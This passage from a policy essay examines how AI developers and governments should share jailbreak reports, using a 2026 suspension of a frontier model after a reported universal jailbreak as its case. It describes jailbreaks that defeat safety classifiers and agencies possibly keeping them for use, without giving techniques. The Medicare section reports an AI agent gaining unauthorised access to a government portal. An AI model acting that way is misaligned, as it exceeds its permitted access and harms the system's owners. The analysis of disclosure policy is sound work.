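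Anthropic has the better evidence on its own question, since weaker models matched Fable 5's results. It is harder to tell whether the technique could have gone further. CAISI's tests are directly relevant, but the published result comes from Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the government had suspended a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly.

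Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its account of 30 June added that the model had also written exploit code. The addition changes little technically, but an official who already knew about the code might well have found the first statement dismissive. Anthropic and the US government also had little trust in each other. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

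The legal basis is uncertain too. Export controls regulate the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders. But Reddie explains that a hosted model stays in the United States while people abroad use it over the internet. It is unclear what, if anything, has been exported. A commentator quoted by The Stack doubted that the main export-control statute covers Fable. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

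A better process could still have been quick. Amazon could have sent its written report to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time on Thursday evening. CAISI could then have reproduced the technique and tried the same task on some older models, which would probably take a weekend. None of these accounts describes CAISI testing Amazon's technique between the call and the order. If officials still wanted action on Monday, they could have asked Anthropic to block such requests until it had a fix. Waiting until Monday would be too long for a jailbreak that clearly gave users help with mass-casualty weapons, so the process would also need an emergency route, with written reasons and a review within days.

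### The effect on allies

The United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) reportedly lost access, as did the UK AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The institute had been testing Fable 5's safeguards only weeks earlier. The order therefore shut out one of the few foreign bodies that could have given the US government an independent assessment of Amazon's report.

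Key (2026) points out in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that practical disruption was small because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. She worries more about the next time, when public services may already depend on a model that can disappear without notice. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to such models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The order came while the G7 countries were meeting (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*), so leaders had to respond within days. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that his country could not carry on like this "and remain sovereign".

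The order withdrew the tool from allies but didn't describe the danger to them. The case for cutting off allied defenders was weak unless officials believed that attackers could use the jailbreak, and in that case allied cyber agencies needed a warning about the attacks to expect. Officials could have told allies which model was affected, what kind of misuse was involved and how long they expected the suspension to last without revealing anything about the technique.

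### What developers have promised governments

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government, some of them continuing earlier work:

- Designated government partners will get earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They will get the safeguards as well, so they can test both before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff alongside them.
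- When someone identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will investigate quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts". It will hand over the new safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, share its threat reports before publication and take part in the federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle.
- Dedicated teams and a large allocation of computing power will support joint research.
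- Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Sharing the safeguards is the most useful of these promises. In June the government had a report that the safeguards had failed but, as far as anyone has shown, no test of its own to compare it with. An agency that already has the model, the current classifier and a contact at the company can check such a report itself.

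The promise to notify is looser because it doesn't define "significant", set a deadline or name the government counterparts. A tighter promise could use the draft severity scale and require, for instance, notice within 24 hours of any jailbreak at level 3 or above. The commitments also don't limit what an agency may do with a jailbreak it receives, and they cover only the American government. Anthropic hopes they could become the start of a template for global coordination, but an ally that wants the same notice would have to negotiate for it.

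Other developers had promised less when the Future of Life Institute compared them in late 2025. Google DeepMind aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a round-the-clock protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological ones. Anthropic itself promised at that time to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's second security level. Most of these promises concerned what models could do, so a developer could keep them all without ever reporting a jailbreak.

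### What testing institutes pass on

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute were finding flaws and reporting them to developers before the Fable 5 dispute. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In both cases OpenAI had invited the testers, given them more access than ordinary users have, and received the findings directly, so nobody had to decide whether to share them with the company.

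The British and American institutes also signed an agreement in 2024, and the British institute then gave the American one its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024). Britain has similar partnerships with Canada and Singapore, and a wider network of institutes first met that year. These examples involve agreements and test results for a whole model, so they don't show whether the institutes share individual jailbreaks with each other, or whether a third country would be told of one.

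This exchange depends on both institutes having access to the models, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the British institute a chance to test it. Comparable American organisations did have the chance. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift". The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

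On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that OpenAI might follow Anthropic's example. The White House later reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites The Telegraph. If The Telegraph's report is right, the companies were at least partly following the government's wishes, and the restriction lasted weeks rather than months.

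Losing access to models does more harm to jailbreak sharing than to most intelligence sharing. A British analyst can read an American report about a router flaw and look for the router in British networks. But if CAISI sends a jailbreak for a model that British testers can't use, they can't reproduce it, grade it or check whether the fix works. American developers also lose out, because a second group of skilled testers will often find what the first missed. A written agreement could give close allies' institutes access on the same day as CAISI, or a fixed number of days later if the US government insists on testing first.

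### May an agency keep a jailbreak for its own use?

No public official text answers this for jailbreaks in particular. The American equities charter dates from 2017, and its exclusions can support either answer.

The equities process's charter can be read as not covering jailbreaks. It excludes misuse of a device's ordinary features, and many jailbreaks are unusual requests to a model designed to answer requests. Its criteria also assume that the vendor can issue a patch and that users will install it. On this reading, an agency that finds a jailbreak may keep it without asking a board, much as it may keep a way of tricking an official into opening a file.

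The opposite reading is that a jailbreak is a way past a security control, because it defeats classifiers that a developer built to stop certain uses. It also raises the conflict that the equities process exists to settle. This reading seems better for universal jailbreaks, which resemble a general failure of a product's security. It is less convincing for a prompt that unlocks one borderline answer.

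Some agencies would have a motive to use jailbreaks themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An agency in that position could use a jailbreak to bypass the safeguards, though there is no public evidence that any agency has done this. A more ordinary use would be against an adversary that relies on an AI model in its own systems, where a jailbreak might make the model reveal or do something useful to the agency.

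How useful it is to keep a jailbreak secret depends on where the model runs. Anthropic retains Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so an agency that used one there would leave its prompts in the company's records. If an adversary runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer gets no such record, and later fixes would not reach that copy. The intelligence case for secrecy is therefore strongest for open-weight models. The usual objection still applies, because hospitals and companies at home may be running the same model and could add filters if warned.

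The equities process no longer covers a flaw once the developer knows of it. If Anthropic tells a US agency about a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, neither the process nor Anthropic's commitments clearly stop the agency from using it on that model before the competitor hears of it. CISA's promise to keep reports out of the equities process applies only to reports made through its own disclosure channel.

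The institutes are also close to agencies with intelligence duties. A 2024 national security memorandum had other agencies share their test results with the American institute, and Pistillo and Stix note that the NSA was among the agencies due to supplement the institute's expertise in an early phase. Pistillo and Stix recommend such institutes as recipients partly because they are neutral, but being neutral between competing companies doesn't mean they can keep a jailbreak from a spy agency in the same government.

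Two rules would resolve most of this. First, state bodies should tell every affected developer about anything they receive in a report or find through access a developer gave them for testing, even if it has intelligence value. Second, an agency that finds a jailbreak by its own means should send it to the equities board, which would have to consider whether other models share the weakness. Developers can get the first rule without a new law by writing it into their access terms.

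### Tiers by clearance and mandate

In 2024, Pistillo and Stix of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed sorting information about dangerous capabilities into zones. They break each capability into precursors, which are simpler skills that the full capability requires. For example, a burglar who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, and before that to handle tools. They arrange the precursors in order, leading towards a red line, a level of risk that nobody should accept without adequate safeguards.

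The scheme then works in four steps:

1. The developer tests a model before release and finds a new precursor.
2. It tells the AI institute immediately, instead of waiting for the launch.
3. The institute protects the information according to its zone. Early precursors might need only ordinary controls, while later ones might be secret or top secret, with a closed list of readers for the most sensitive.
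4. The institute alerts its counterparts abroad, provided they can protect the information equally well.

For the last step, Pistillo and Stix suggest a new marking, "REL TO AISI", which would release a document to AI safety institute staff who have clearance and a need to know. If that is still too broad, the sender could use a tearline.

The proposal concerns what models can do, but a government could also rate jailbreaks by how far along the path each one gets an attacker. A jailbreak that extracts general chemistry would sit in an early zone, and one that extracts a tested production method would sit near the red line. Several jailbreaks in a row, each reaching one zone further, would be a sign to an institute that a developer's defences were weakening. A universal jailbreak could skip most of the zones at once, so governments would still need a separate rating of how broad each technique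 is.

Classification would also hinder the people fixing the flaws. Pistillo and Stix suggest that selected staff at developers get security clearances. But Anthropic employs many foreign engineers, and the June order showed how quickly rules based on nationality can lock them out. If a jailbreak report were marked secret, only a handful of the company's staff might be allowed to read about a flaw in their own product. It would be more practical to classify the harmful output and any intelligence about attackers, and keep the technique under a strict commercial marking. Pistillo and Stix believe the British institute most likely already handles developers' information this way, below the level of secret.

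A "REL TO AISI" marking would also need a list of countries, because the institutes and similar bodies that Pistillo and Stix mention include ones in Kenya, Singapore and China, which few American officials would treat alike. The European Union's AI Office is also a regulator, so a developer might fear that a report to its technical staff would lead to a fine. Pistillo and Stix propose a firewall between the office's safety unit and its enforcement staff, or legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

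*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea for sharing estimates of AI risk, such as how much a model would help someone plan a cyberattack. The September report draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Participants favoured publishing general findings widely while reserving detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on each recipient's security clearance and legal mandate. The report is about risk estimates rather than jailbreaks, and it lists tiered disclosure as a subject for research without offering a tested design.

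It is still useful to distinguish clearance, which shows whether a body can keep a secret, from mandate, which shows whether it would use the information in its work. The table applies both criteria to a severe biology jailbreak that is not yet fixed.

| Recipient | Can it protect the technique? | What is its job? | What should it get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute with access to the model | Yes | Reproduce and grade the jailbreak | The technique and harmless test requests |
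| Intelligence agency | Yes, very well | Watch for groups that might misuse it | The affected models and signs of misuse, without the technique |
| Health ministry | Perhaps not | Prepare for an outbreak | The kind of harm and how likely it is |
| Regulator | It varies | Check that the developer acted properly | Dates, severity and the state of the fix |

Sharing jailbreaks based on clearance alone would be a mistake. It would give the intelligence agency everything, even though the agency can't repair the model, and leave out the health ministry, which would have to treat the victims.

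### The Medicare case, and when reporting is a duty

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. This was an incident (something a model did to a real system) rather than a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards), but it shows that an ally's government can be the last to learn of something on its own network.

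At least nine weeks passed between the access in June and the notice in September, and Australia's close alliance with the United States does not appear to have shortened the delay. OpenAI may not have noticed the access immediately, which would account for some of it. But whoever runs a portal needs to know quickly, because only they can check what an intruder opened, and the records of it may not last. After nine weeks, a government can still write a report about an intrusion but has little chance to limit it.

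Part of the difficulty is that people use the same words for different duties. The Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and goes in every direction, so it relies on trust. Reporting starts when an event meets a set definition, normally goes from a company to an authority, and is usually required by law. Response means containing the damage, which takes staff that a reporting law does not by itself provide.

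Most jailbreaks fall under sharing rather than mandatory reporting, because nobody has yet used them to cause harm. The Forum wants to keep them there because it fears that reporting duties would discourage sharing. It represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow duties, but the concern is reasonable. A researcher's first rough message about a possible jailbreak shouldn't start a legal deadline. However, a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could remain unreported for months because no one had been hurt. A severity threshold would close this gap without requiring a report for every odd prompt.

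Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a firm duty to report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause, and companies must keep their records for at least five years.

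Under a 15-day limit, Australia would have heard of the Medicare access weeks earlier, provided OpenAI knew of it. But the European duty is to report to European authorities, so Australia would hear nothing through it unless someone in Europe passed the report on. An ally can close that gap with its own law or, faster, by requiring AI developers, in their contracts, to give notice within, say, 72 hours of any unauthorised access to a system in its territory.

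### Which governments should a developer tell?

A developer that has just confirmed a serious jailbreak can work through these points in order. It should settle most of the answers in advance, because Anthropic had only 90 minutes in June 2026.

1. Check whether a law, licence or contract already requires a report, in which countries, and by what hour. Voluntary sharing can wait for this, but not the other way round.
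2. If anyone has misused the jailbreak, tell the government of each country where there are victims at the same time as the developer's own government. An ally should not learn of an intrusion on its own systems from the news.
3. Send the technique to a state testing institute that has access to the affected model and can reproduce the result. One or two such bodies are usually enough.
4. Before sending it, get written terms on use. They should limit the recipient to testing and defence, forbid it to pass the technique to intelligence or military users, and require it to report a suspected leak within 24 hours. If it refuses, send a general description instead.
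5. Find out whom the recipient must tell, including other ministries and anyone entitled to request its documents.
6. List the allied countries where hospitals, banks or power companies depend on the model. Their cyber agencies need the affected versions and protective steps, and they need them before any suspension takes effect.
7. Where one government insists on hearing first, record the reason and set a date for telling the others. A head start of two days is easier to defend than one with no end.
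8. Don't accept a classification that would stop the engineers who must write the fix from reading the report.
9. Know which customers and staff an order based on nationality would affect. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need such controls. A developer with reliable records may be able to comply without switching the model off for everyone, though collecting nationality data has its own privacy costs.
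10. Name a person and a deputy who can answer a government's call at any hour, and give them the authority to block one kind of request immediately. Officials who can get a small restriction within the hour have less reason to demand a shutdown.
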